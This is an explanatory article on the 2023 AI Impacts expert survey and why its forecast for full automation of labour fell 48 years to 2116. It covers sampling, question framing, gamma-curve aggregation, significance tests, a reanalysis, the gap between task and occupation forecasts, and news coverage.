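# The 48-year drop in AI researchers' forecast for full automation of labour (2023 survey)

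## What the researchers were asked and what they answered

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. That was 48 years earlier than the combined answer of 2164 from the summer of 2022, when the group had asked researchers the same question.

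AI Impacts calls this milestone full automation of labour (FAOL). A companion question is about tasks instead of occupations, and the group calls that milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Both questions are part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which also covers narrower feats, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the risks of advanced AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, first ran it with colleagues in 2016. They kept almost all the questions the same in 2022 and 2023 so they could compare answers across the years.

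To get a date such as 2116, AI Impacts turns each respondent's answers into a curve of probability against time, averages the curves, and takes the year at which the average reaches 50%.

### Who ran the surveys and who answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in January 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025. Both versions have identical tables of FAOL and HLMI dates.

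The two versions of the paper list different funders. The journal version names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while the preprint names only Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey but never paid for it, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was behind the fund, went bankrupt, according to AI Impacts' summary of that year's results, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace addresses whether funders could bias the answers. She argues that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias, and that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find anyway. Her argument is about motives. More usefully for readers, the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and has posted the anonymised answers, so anyone can recompute the dates.

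For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. These were a random half of the authors, because AI Impacts was splitting its address list with another survey. The survey ran from June 12 to August 3, and 738 people (17%) responded.

In 2023 the group widened the pool to six venues, adding ICLR, another machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The first invitations went out on October 11 and most of the rest on October 15. The survey closed on October 24. By then, 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, had answered at least one question.

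The 2023 survey included researchers from four new venues as well as the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, but this change can account for only a small part of the 48-year drop. Of the 2023 participants, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts from the original venues with those from the new ones, and the years by which the two groups gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 50% chance were about six years apart.

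The harder problem is that 85% of those invited did not answer. If researchers with strong views on the subject answered more readily than the rest, the average would be off, and the answers alone would not show by how much. The invitation therefore described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though it linked to earlier surveys and carried some of the authors' names, so a curious recipient could find out more. People who had not responded got several reminders. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes a pilot with two random sets of 1,003 addresses, in which the group offered payment to only one set. That set answered at a substantially higher rate, and the group then offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes.

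Afterwards Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the base rate. Most of the traits the team checked had no statistically significant link to people's forecasts for HLMI. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. This check used forecasts about tasks, not occupations, so it is indirect evidence about the 2116 figure.

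There is also little sign that people especially enthusiastic or worried about AI dominated the sample. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. The lower figure for 2022 probably matters less for FAOL than for other questions, because FAOL was in the first of that year's seven topics and people who quit could have done so after answering it.

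### What counts as full automation

The 2023 survey used the same definitions as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), whose questionnaire gives the exact wording. An occupation counts as automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point "when all occupations are fully automatable".

Respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

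Readers who overlook that second instruction will misread the 2116 date. The researchers were forecasting what machines could do, not unemployment or the year in which people stop working. Suppose a machine could drive every truck route for less than a driver costs, but the law forbids it or haulage firms are slow to buy. Truck driving would then be fully automatable in the survey's sense, even if every truck still had a person at the wheel.

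In other ways the bar is very high. Machines must work without human help, and they must be cheaper as well as better than human workers. The definition also covers *all* occupations, so a single one that machines can't yet do is enough to delay the date. A respondent could expect machines to be capable of nearly all present-day work by 2050 and, without contradiction, put full automation a century later.

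The survey defines HLMI similarly, as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and gives the same two instructions about human advantages and feasibility. The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which the FAOL questions did not. Although the two milestones sound almost alike, the 2023 answers gave a 50% year of 2047 for HLMI, nearly seventy years earlier than for FAOL.

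### The order of the questions

Before the question about full automation, respondents read what it means for an occupation to be automatable and gave forecasts for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The question about AI researchers seems to have been awkward to answer. In 2023, about one in ten of the respondents asked for a number of years skipped it, making it the most-skipped of the survey's ordinary questions.

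Next, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable and forecast a date for it. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 write-ins into standard occupational categories. The largest were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), and healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), followed by management and the arts. Quite a few AI researchers seem to have thought that work close to their own would be among the last to become automatable.

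The question about all occupations came after respondents had given dates for five jobs, at least one of them chosen because it looked hard to automate. Full automation cannot arrive before the last job becomes automatable, so a consistent respondent had to give a date for full automation at least as late as the latest one they had already given.

### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts asked for these dates in two formats and randomly assigned half the respondents to each. Respondents kept the same format throughout the survey to limit confusion.

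In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach given probabilities. The FAOL question begins "In how many years do you expect full automation of labor", and respondents enter three numbers of years: one for a 10% chance, one for 50% (an "even chance" in the question's wording) and one for 90%.

In the fixed-years framing, the times are given and the respondent supplies the probabilities. Here the question is how likely it is that full automation will happen within the next 10, 20 and 50 years, and the respondent fills in three percentages. (The HLMI version has 40 years in place of 50. That was a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

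Only the fixed-probabilities framing lets respondents state a distant date directly. A researcher who thought in 2023 that full automation had an even chance of arriving by 2116 would write 93 beside "even chance". The latest date in the fixed-years framing is 2073, so there she could only enter some percentage below 50 for that year, and her 50% year would then depend on the curve that AI Impacts fits to her three answers.

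The fixed-years framing produced later dates in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues write in the preprint that they do not know whether either framing is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

### How 2,778 respondents became 774

The questionnaire is too long for one sitting, so AI Impacts sent most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. It gave some respondents the HLMI version of the question about general human-level performance and a smaller number the FAOL version. In 2023 this produced 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

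The 2116 date comes from 28% of the 2,778 researchers who took the survey, so calling it the forecast of all 2,778 overstates the sample more than threefold. The smaller sample makes the date less precise but doesn't bias it, because the question was assigned at random. AI Impacts rightly points this out to critics who took the smaller counts as a sign that respondents were skipping questions. The 2022 survey's date, 2164, is even less precise because it comes from 202 people, split between the two formats.

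The table below gives the dates and the number of answers behind them, as Grace and colleagues report them in the journal version.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL: year with a 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| FAOL: year with a 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL: number of answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| HLMI: year with a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI: year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
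| HLMI: number of answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |

The counts for 2016 include every response, while those for 2022 and 2023 exclude answers the team removed as invalid, such as probabilities that fell over time. The journal version gives the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2136 in its running text but 2138 in its table, and the preprint's table also has 2138.

The 2164 date for FAOL was not public when the 2022 survey first made news. In its summary of that survey, AI Impacts gave a date for HLMI and explained that it had not yet analysed the answers on FAOL. The January 2024 preprint reports the FAOL dates from both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and uses the earlier one as the baseline.

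The 48-year drop is measured from a high baseline, because the 50% year for FAOL had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164. Part of the drop only reversed this increase. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% year moved 22 years earlier. The 10% year moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2037, which is one year later than in the 2016 survey.

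## How the 50% year is calculated and how firm the 48-year fall is

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a time and a probability. Grace and colleagues turn the pairs into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. One adjustable number sets the shape of the climb, and another stretches it over a longer or shorter period. A computer searches for the two numbers that bring the curve closest to the respondent's answers by minimising the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three pairs, where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for time tᵢ and F is the curve.

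The team then averages the respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each future year. These means form the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%. For full automation of labour (FAOL) in the 2023 survey, that year was 2116, 93 years away.

In its write-up of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts calls this average an "equal mixture" of the individual curves. This means that if you pick a respondent at random and then draw a year at random according to that person's curve, the year will be 2116 or earlier half the time.

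This is different from averaging the respondents' own 50% dates or taking the middle one. An invented example shows how far apart the three results can be. Suppose only three people answer, each with a curve of the form F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where t is years from now and m is the person's own 50% point. (This is the gamma curve with its shape number set to 1.) An optimist has an m of 15 years, a moderate 60 and a sceptic 400.

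| Invented respondent | 50% point at first | Chance by year 57 | 50% point after the sceptic's change | Chance by year 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 15 years | 93% | 15 years | 89% |
| Moderate | 60 years | 48% | 60 years | 42% |
| Sceptic | 400 years | 9% | 150 years | 20% |
| Average of the three chances | | 50% | | 50% |

At first the average curve crosses 50% after about 57 years, while the mean of the three dates is 158 years and the median is 60. If the sceptic moves from 400 years to 150 and the other two don't change their forecasts, the average curve crosses 50% ten years earlier, at about 47 years. The median is still 60, which is the moderate's date. A fall in the aggregate date therefore doesn't show that the typical respondent expects the milestone any sooner.

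The ten-year fall also looks smaller as a change in probability. The average chance by year 47 was already 46% before the sceptic's change, so a rise of four percentage points moved the date by a decade. A small rise moves the date a long way wherever the average curve is fairly flat, as the survey's curves for full automation are. The 2022 survey's average curve reached 10% in 2050 and 50% in 2164. A straight line between those points reaches about 33% in 2116, and the real curve was probably somewhat higher, since such curves flatten as they climb. On that rough estimate, the 48-year fall amounts to a rise in the probability of full automation by 2116 from something over a third to a half.

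### How much depends on the fitted curve

About half of the people who forecast FAOL were given the fixed-years framing, which stops at 2073. Their contribution to the average in 2116, 43 years later, therefore comes from the gamma curve.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports that the median answers in the fixed-years framing were 0% for 10 years, 2% for 20 years and 10% for 50 years. If a respondent gave exactly those figures, a gamma curve fitted through the last two points would reach 50% after roughly 160 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, would reach it after roughly 230 years when fitted through the same points. This respondent's 50% date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

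The group's date is less fragile because the two curves are close at year 93, at about 26% and 22%, and only their height in that year enters the average for 2116. This may partly explain why Adamczewski found that the average curve barely moved when he replaced the gamma distribution with other families. Still, all these families continue smoothly from the answers people gave, and none can show what probability a fixed-years respondent would have given for 2116.

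### What happens to "never"

In the fixed-probabilities framing, some people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues kept these answers, counting them as 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data and as the largest number any other respondent had given in the 2022 data.

If the team averaged dates, the huge number chosen to stand in for "never" would decide the result. Asked in how many years there would be an even chance of full automation, respondents in 2023 gave a median answer of 70, while the mean, according to Adamczewski, was about 784,000. About three answers of 100,000,000 among some 390 people would be enough to produce such a mean. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because a curve that starts to rise in a million years and one that starts in a hundred million are both at zero in 2116. In the invented example, a sceptic who switched from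 400 years to "never" would move the 50% point only from 57 years to 68, whichever huge number was used.

Grace and colleagues write in the preprint that their analysis was "insensitive to the value of this upper bound". That sentence is about the 2023 data. The 2022 rule used a smaller stand-in for "never", which can only make a forecast look earlier. If that rule had any effect, it made the 2164 date too early and the fall look smaller than it was.

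### Testing the fall

Two surveys would give somewhat different dates by chance even if opinion had not changed. To test whether chance could explain the fall, Grace and colleagues compared how many years people in each survey's fixed-probabilities framing gave for an even chance of full automation. They used Yuen's test, which suits data with a few enormous values. It drops the same share of the smallest and largest answers from each group, averages the rest to get a "trimmed mean", and compares the two trimmed means. The team used the bootstrap version, in which a computer redraws samples from the data many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

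The trimmed mean was 37.5 years lower in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.1 to 62.0 years. The p-value was .0052, so if opinion had not changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 200 surveys.

This is good evidence that forecasts moved earlier, but 37.5 is not a second measurement of the 48-year fall. The test leaves out everyone in the fixed-years framing. It needs no gamma curves, and it averages dates, while the headline figure comes from averaging probabilities. It also discards the most extreme answers, which the headline figure includes. Grace and colleagues draw 95% bands around the average curves for the two surveys but give no interval for the 48-year difference. The interval around 37.5 is wide, which suggests that an interval for the 48-year difference would be wide too.

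The same test on other milestones shows where opinion moved. These are the results for the two general milestones and the five occupation questions:

| Milestone | Fall in trimmed mean, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | .0052 |
| Last occupation, named by the respondent | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | .026 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | .0066 |
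| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | .0001 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | .041 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | .006 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | .91 |

Forecasts for truck drivers did not change. Those for the last occupation fell almost as much as those for full automation, as expected from the definition. The researchers surveyed in 2023 mostly expected the final stages of automation to come sooner. These rows are not independent evidence, though, because the same people answered all the occupation questions one after another. A respondent in a hopeful mood would have given earlier dates for several occupations.

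Grace and colleagues ran the same test on 39 milestones, so chance alone would produce about two p-values below .05. Thirteen milestones had p-values that low, and the forecasts for all thirteen had moved earlier. This is strong evidence of a general shift towards earlier dates, which makes it less likely that the result for FAOL is a fluke from running many tests.

The forecast for HLMI, the question about tasks, fell by fewer years than the one for FAOL, but the HLMI result is much more precise. Between the two surveys, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shrank from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL shrank from 142 years to 93. Both waits shrank by a little over a third, and FAOL's fell by more years largely because it was longer to begin with.

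### The 2022 baseline

The 2022 survey is the weaker half of the comparison because it had only about a hundred FAOL answers in each framing, and the trimmed mean used even fewer. According to AI Impacts, people who had taken part in certain earlier surveys also got the same questions again in 2022, so that the team could follow their opinions over time.

The venues added in 2023 are a smaller worry. Forecasts from the old and new venues differed by six years, but which group's was earlier is not given in the appendix of the journal version. Either way, since more than half of the participants came from the original two venues, a comparison restricted to those would show a fall of between 45 and 51 years.

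The rise between 2016 and 2022 raises a bigger doubt about the 48-year fall, because it made 2164 the highest of the three results. After a noisy series reaches its highest value, the next value will usually be lower even if nothing real has changed. The rise rests on about 300 answers across the two surveys, and the date for HLMI moved by only one year over the same six years. It's quite possible that the 2022 sample happened to include a slightly larger share of sceptics than the field as a whole.

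The high 2022 baseline may have been partly genuine, because researchers may have become more cautious after 2016. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey had later forecast dates in the newer surveys, as did truck driving, surgery and retail sales. The published tests compare only 2022 with 2023, so they can't show whether researchers had become more cautious before then. They are fairly strong evidence that the later fall was not entirely due to chance.

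### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data on its own website. He questioned each step of the calculation.

Adamczewski's sharpest criticism is of the curve fitting. With two adjustable numbers, a gamma curve can match two of a respondent's answers exactly, but in general not all three. The fitting rule makes this worse by treating an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, even though moving from 94% to 99% is a much larger change in belief than moving from 50% to 55%. As a result, the curve often matches two answers and misses the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

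He tried a rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three answers. Neither changed the average curve much. So although the gamma fits misrepresent a fair number of individuals, this has little effect on the 2116 date.

Adamczewski is more tentative about how to average the respondents' curves. The ordinary mean barely changes when a small probability becomes ten times smaller. For example, 10% and 1% average to 5.5%, while 10% and 0.1% average to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive to such differences, but it fails here because many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer cannot distinguish them from those values, and a single such curve can pull the whole average to that extreme. Adamczewski chooses the median, the probability that half the respondents exceed in a given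 year, but he calls the mean "a reasonable option" and rates his confidence that the median is better as "very low".

Adamczewski is much surer that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. The 95% bands in the original charts show only how precisely the survey estimates the average, but a casual reader could take them for the range of opinion. He instead shades the middle half of the individual curves, because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the entire chart. For full automation, he finds that the probabilities for both 2080 and 2100 cluster near either zero or 100%. The 50% year of 2116 therefore reflects the averaging of two opposing groups more than agreement on a date.

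His last change combines the questions about tasks and occupations, weighted equally, into one forecast. The table compares his preferred result with his rerun of the original method.

| Method and question | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski's method, tasks and occupations combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

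The median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

The 2073 date falls between the dates for tasks and occupations because it mixes the two questions, so it is not a corrected version of 2116. When Adamczewski keeps the questions separate and applies his other changes, the 50% years are very similar to the published ones. This similarity does not extend to the upper end of the FAOL curve. With the original method, the average curve takes more than seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%, because a minority of the individual curves stay low for that long.

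His rerun of the original method also gives 2110 for FAOL, six years before the published date, probably because of differences in code or data cleaning. Grace and colleagues mention that such changes moved the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. On a flatter curve, an equally small change would move the date by more years.

Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 survey, so his report doesn't show how large the fall from the 2022 date would be if both dates were calculated with medians. AI Impacts recommends his report and its open-source code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The earlier analysis relied on notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski says AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future surveys.

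## Why asking about occupations gives a much later date than asking about tasks

The distant date for full automation of labour (FAOL) is hard to square with what researchers said about tasks. On AI Impacts' definitions, FAOL should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI):

1. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Every occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones.
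3. So once HLMI exists, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that is FAOL.

Yet the 50% year for FAOL was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reported a 122-year wait for FAOL and noted that it was much longer than the wait for HLMI.

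In *"High-Level Machine Intelligence" and "Full Automation of Labor" in the AI Impacts Surveys*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys writes that Grace originally meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one. HLMI would then be the harder milestone, and its date should be similar to FAOL's but somewhat later.

AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so it is very unlikely that the FAOL question simply went to more sceptical people, let alone in all three surveys. The curve fitting isn't to blame either, because the gap already appears in the raw answers. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

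| What respondents estimated | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Among people who gave numbers of years, the median wait was 40 years for a 10% chance of FAOL and only 50 years for a 90% chance of HLMI.

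### Is an occupation a bundle of tasks?

Labour economists often treat work as a collection of tasks, and they have found that estimates of automation risk depend on whether they assess whole occupations or individual tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the best-known case. Frey and Osborne rated 702 US occupations as wholes and put 47% of them at high risk of automation. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the different tasks within each job, the estimate fell to between 9% and 14% across OECD countries.

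In that case, judging whole occupations made automation look more likely, the reverse of AI Impacts' result. The two results are compatible because the economists counted jobs at risk, while AI Impacts asked when machines could do the last job or task. But they are evidence against any general rule that experts are more cautious about occupations than about tasks.

The second premise depends on what counts as a task. A surgeon reads scans, makes incisions, closes wounds and explains risks to patients. A machine could do each of these better than her and still be a poor surgeon if it couldn't decide whether to operate, or notice halfway through that the plan was wrong. If such judgement is also a task, HLMI requires it and the premise holds. Someone who counts only specific pieces of assigned work as tasks would exclude judgement, and so have good reason to expect HLMI before full automation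 of labour.

Surgeons and managers also carry responsibility, in that someone can sue or dismiss them. This shouldn't affect the forecast, because if patients or courts insist on having a human to blame, that is either an advantage of being human as such or a reason not to adopt a capable machine, and AI Impacts told respondents to ignore both. Some respondents may have counted it anyway.

The wording of the FAOL question supports the broad meaning, because it calls the work of any occupation "the task" that machines would carry out and so treats the occupation itself as a task. It also requires only that such machines could be built, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. Taken literally, FAOL is therefore slightly easier to reach than HLMI.

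### The proposed explanations

Grace and colleagues write in both versions of their paper that they don't know what causes the gap. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues mention four possibilities besides the debatable link between tasks and occupations:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- FAOL respondents had first thought about particular jobs.
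- "Occupation" may have brought physical work to mind when "task" did not.
- Some people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

In the journal version, Grace and colleagues keep the points about science and the preceding questions but drop those about physical work and adoption. They say more generally that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected.

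Only the HLMI question assumes that science carries on without major disruption, but this difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Suppose it did, and researchers regarded HLMI and FAOL as the same event. They give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science carries on, but in Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% only in 2051. For fear of disruption to explain that gap, researchers would need to think a disruption big enough to stall AI was at least 60% likely before mid-century.

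The LessWrong post finds no good candidate for such a disruption. Nuclear war, catastrophic climate change and a pandemic much worse than COVID all seem fairly unlikely in that time. A successful campaign to halt AI development would count, but the gap was already there in 2016, before the campaign group PauseAI existed. Its author also doubts that most respondents read the questions closely enough for the clause to matter.

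The questions respondents answered beforehand are a more promising explanation. According to the post, HLMI respondents first gave forecasts for four of the survey's 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO. Researchers gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance within ten years. FAOL respondents instead thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who were unsure what "all tasks" or "all occupations" includes may have taken these examples as typical.

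But the thought of a last, hardest job can't fully explain the later dates, because respondents gave surgeons and AI researchers later dates than HLMI before they had named that job. An operation is a task, so machines that can do every task can perform one. Something about the word "occupation", or about those particular jobs, had already led respondents to give later dates.

Physical work seems unlikely to explain the gap. The post's author points out that if respondents took HLMI to be purely mental, they must have expected robotics research to need more than 50 further years, with AI's help, to match the human hand. Many of the jobs they expected to be automated last were in computing and the sciences, which also suggests that physical work isn't the main obstacle. They gave a later date for AI researchers than for surgeons. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the obstacles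 to automation identified by Frey and Osborne's experts included creative and social intelligence as well as perception and manipulation.

The explanation that respondents were thinking about adoption is harder to dismiss. "Full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to an economy, and the fixed-years version of the question asks how likely it is that this "will happen". The suggestion also came out of question testing, in which, according to AI Impacts, people said aloud how they understood the questions as they took the survey. This is weak evidence, but of the other explanations, only the one about physical work has even that much.

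But if adoption explains the entire gap, respondents expect people to keep their jobs for more than 50 years after machines can do them better and more cheaply. A commenter on the post thinks competition would prevent this, since a firm that automated everything except its chief executive would lose to one that automated the chief executive too. The forecasts for easier jobs also fit this explanation poorly. Researchers gave retail sales and truck driving an even chance of becoming automatable within about a dozen years, which would be remarkably fast if they meant that machines would have replaced the workers by then.

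The post's author finds none of the explanations fully satisfactory and tentatively guesses that people imagine a "task" as narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes duties too vague to write down. Two forecasts from 2023 fit this guess well. Researchers gave AI an even chance of being able, within 19 years, to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. They expected the occupation of AI researcher to take longer to automate than any of the 39 tasks, including solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, which they put at 27 years. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks only had to be feasible for a well-funded lab, while automating the occupation also had to be cheaper than employing people.

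Several of these causes may contribute, and the published results can't separate them. The author suggests asking the same people both questions. Another proposal is to check in the existing data whether HLMI respondents who happened to get harder tasks also gave later dates for HLMI, which would show that the examples matter. Respondents' comments may also provide direct evidence. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire followed the FAOL question with two optional boxes, one for comments on how respondents had interpreted it and one for the considerations behind their answers.

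### Asking for years or for probabilities

Respondents' dates also depended on whether AI Impacts gave them years and asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) or gave them probabilities and asked for years (the fixed-probabilities framing). In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing. Even the 34-year wait was shorter than the wait in the 2022 survey's combined forecast. But the 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the two surveys.

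For full automation of labour (FAOL), Adamczewski's raw answers allow a direct comparison of the two framings only at a probability of 10%. The median answers reach 10% after 40 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and after 50 years in the fixed-years framing. A direct comparison at 50% isn't possible, because even the mean fixed-years answer was only 25% for the last year AI Impacts asked about.

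The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both question formats, so the format doesn't explain it. Changing the format also had a smaller effect, doubling the wait for HLMI, while asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the wait, from 24 years to 93.

Grace and colleagues count such framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

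### A third estimate, from progress so far

AI Impacts also tried to estimate the timing without asking for a date. It asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how many years, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The team assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. If a respondent said an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 20 years.

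The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Even 19 years may be too long, because the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, against 17% who said the first half. The formula in the journal version's appendix also counts from when the respondent started in the area, so unless the team subtracted the years already worked, the time remaining would be shorter.

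The bigger weakness is that human-level performance in an area of research differs from human-level performance at everything. Some areas are defined by what a system does, such as speech recognition, and others by a method, such as reinforcement learning. Together they don't cover all human work, and no particular share of them has to reach human level before machines can do every task. Grace and colleagues argue only that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own field to reach human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole.

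That is a reasonable argument for treating 19 years as rough support for the HLMI date, but it is weaker as evidence against the FAOL date. A research area looks more like a group of well-specified tasks than like a job, so if people think too narrowly when they hear "task", they may also think too narrowly when asked about a research area.

### What the wording means for the 48 years

AI Impacts used the same question about full automation of labour (FAOL) in 2022 and 2023. If its wording adds the same number of years to everyone's answer in both surveys, it doesn't affect the 48-year drop between them.

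The wording may instead multiply the wait by a constant factor. The wait for FAOL was about 3.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023, which fits a constant factor better than a fixed addition. The ratio was only 2.7 in 2016, however. If the wording does multiply the wait, removing its effect still leaves a drop, but only of roughly 14 years, the same as the fall in the wait for HLMI. The effect may also have changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since ChatGPT came out in that time and may have changed what researchers pictured when they read about machines doing jobs.

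Even if the bias is constant, 2116 is unreliable as a date. Researchers drawn at random from the same group gave a 50% chance of what may be the same event by either 2047 or 2116, depending on which question they were asked. The LessWrong post's author would round 2116 to "maybe never", partly because AI Impacts did not design the survey to measure predictions beyond 2100. The author is therefore unsure whether the typical AI researcher expects human-level AI in the foreseeable future.

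## How the figure was reported and how later evidence bears on it

The forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116 in little more than a year, which brought it 48 years closer but left it most of a century away. Grace and her colleagues reported both the distance and the change. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable would reach 50% "as late as 2116", in contrast with 2047 for all tasks. They stated the 13-year fall for tasks, but for occupations they gave only the 2022 survey's date in brackets, without stating the 48-year drop. On its blog, AI Impacts instead began its list of findings with the change: "Expected time to human-level performance dropped 1-5 decades".

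That range runs from 13 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to 48 years for FAOL. For context, AI Impacts added that the HLMI forecast had shifted by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. It didn't mention that the FAOL forecast had moved later by more than 25 years over the same period, which would have made the 48-year drop look less dramatic.

### Which date the news reports led with

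In January 2024 the technology news sites VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the HLMI date before the FAOL date, which was sensible because the abstract uses the same order and more than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question. Catacora (2024) put the FAOL date, 2116, in the headline of *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, an article for the workplace news site Allwork.Space. After the journal version came out in October 2025, the payments news site PYMNTS covered the survey in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, whose title gives the HLMI date.

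*AI experts' minds were blown by last year's pace of AI development* (2024), on the news site Mashable, called the changes "downright drastic shifts" and reported them only as falls of 13 and 48 years, without the forecast dates. Someone who read only this article would learn that researchers expected full automation nearly half a century sooner than before, but not that the forecast still put a 50% chance of it 93 years away.

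| Outlet | First 50% date given | Gives both dates? | Change in the FAOL forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 2047 | Yes | "down a significant 48 years" |
| The Decoder | 2047 | Yes | From 2164 to 2116 |
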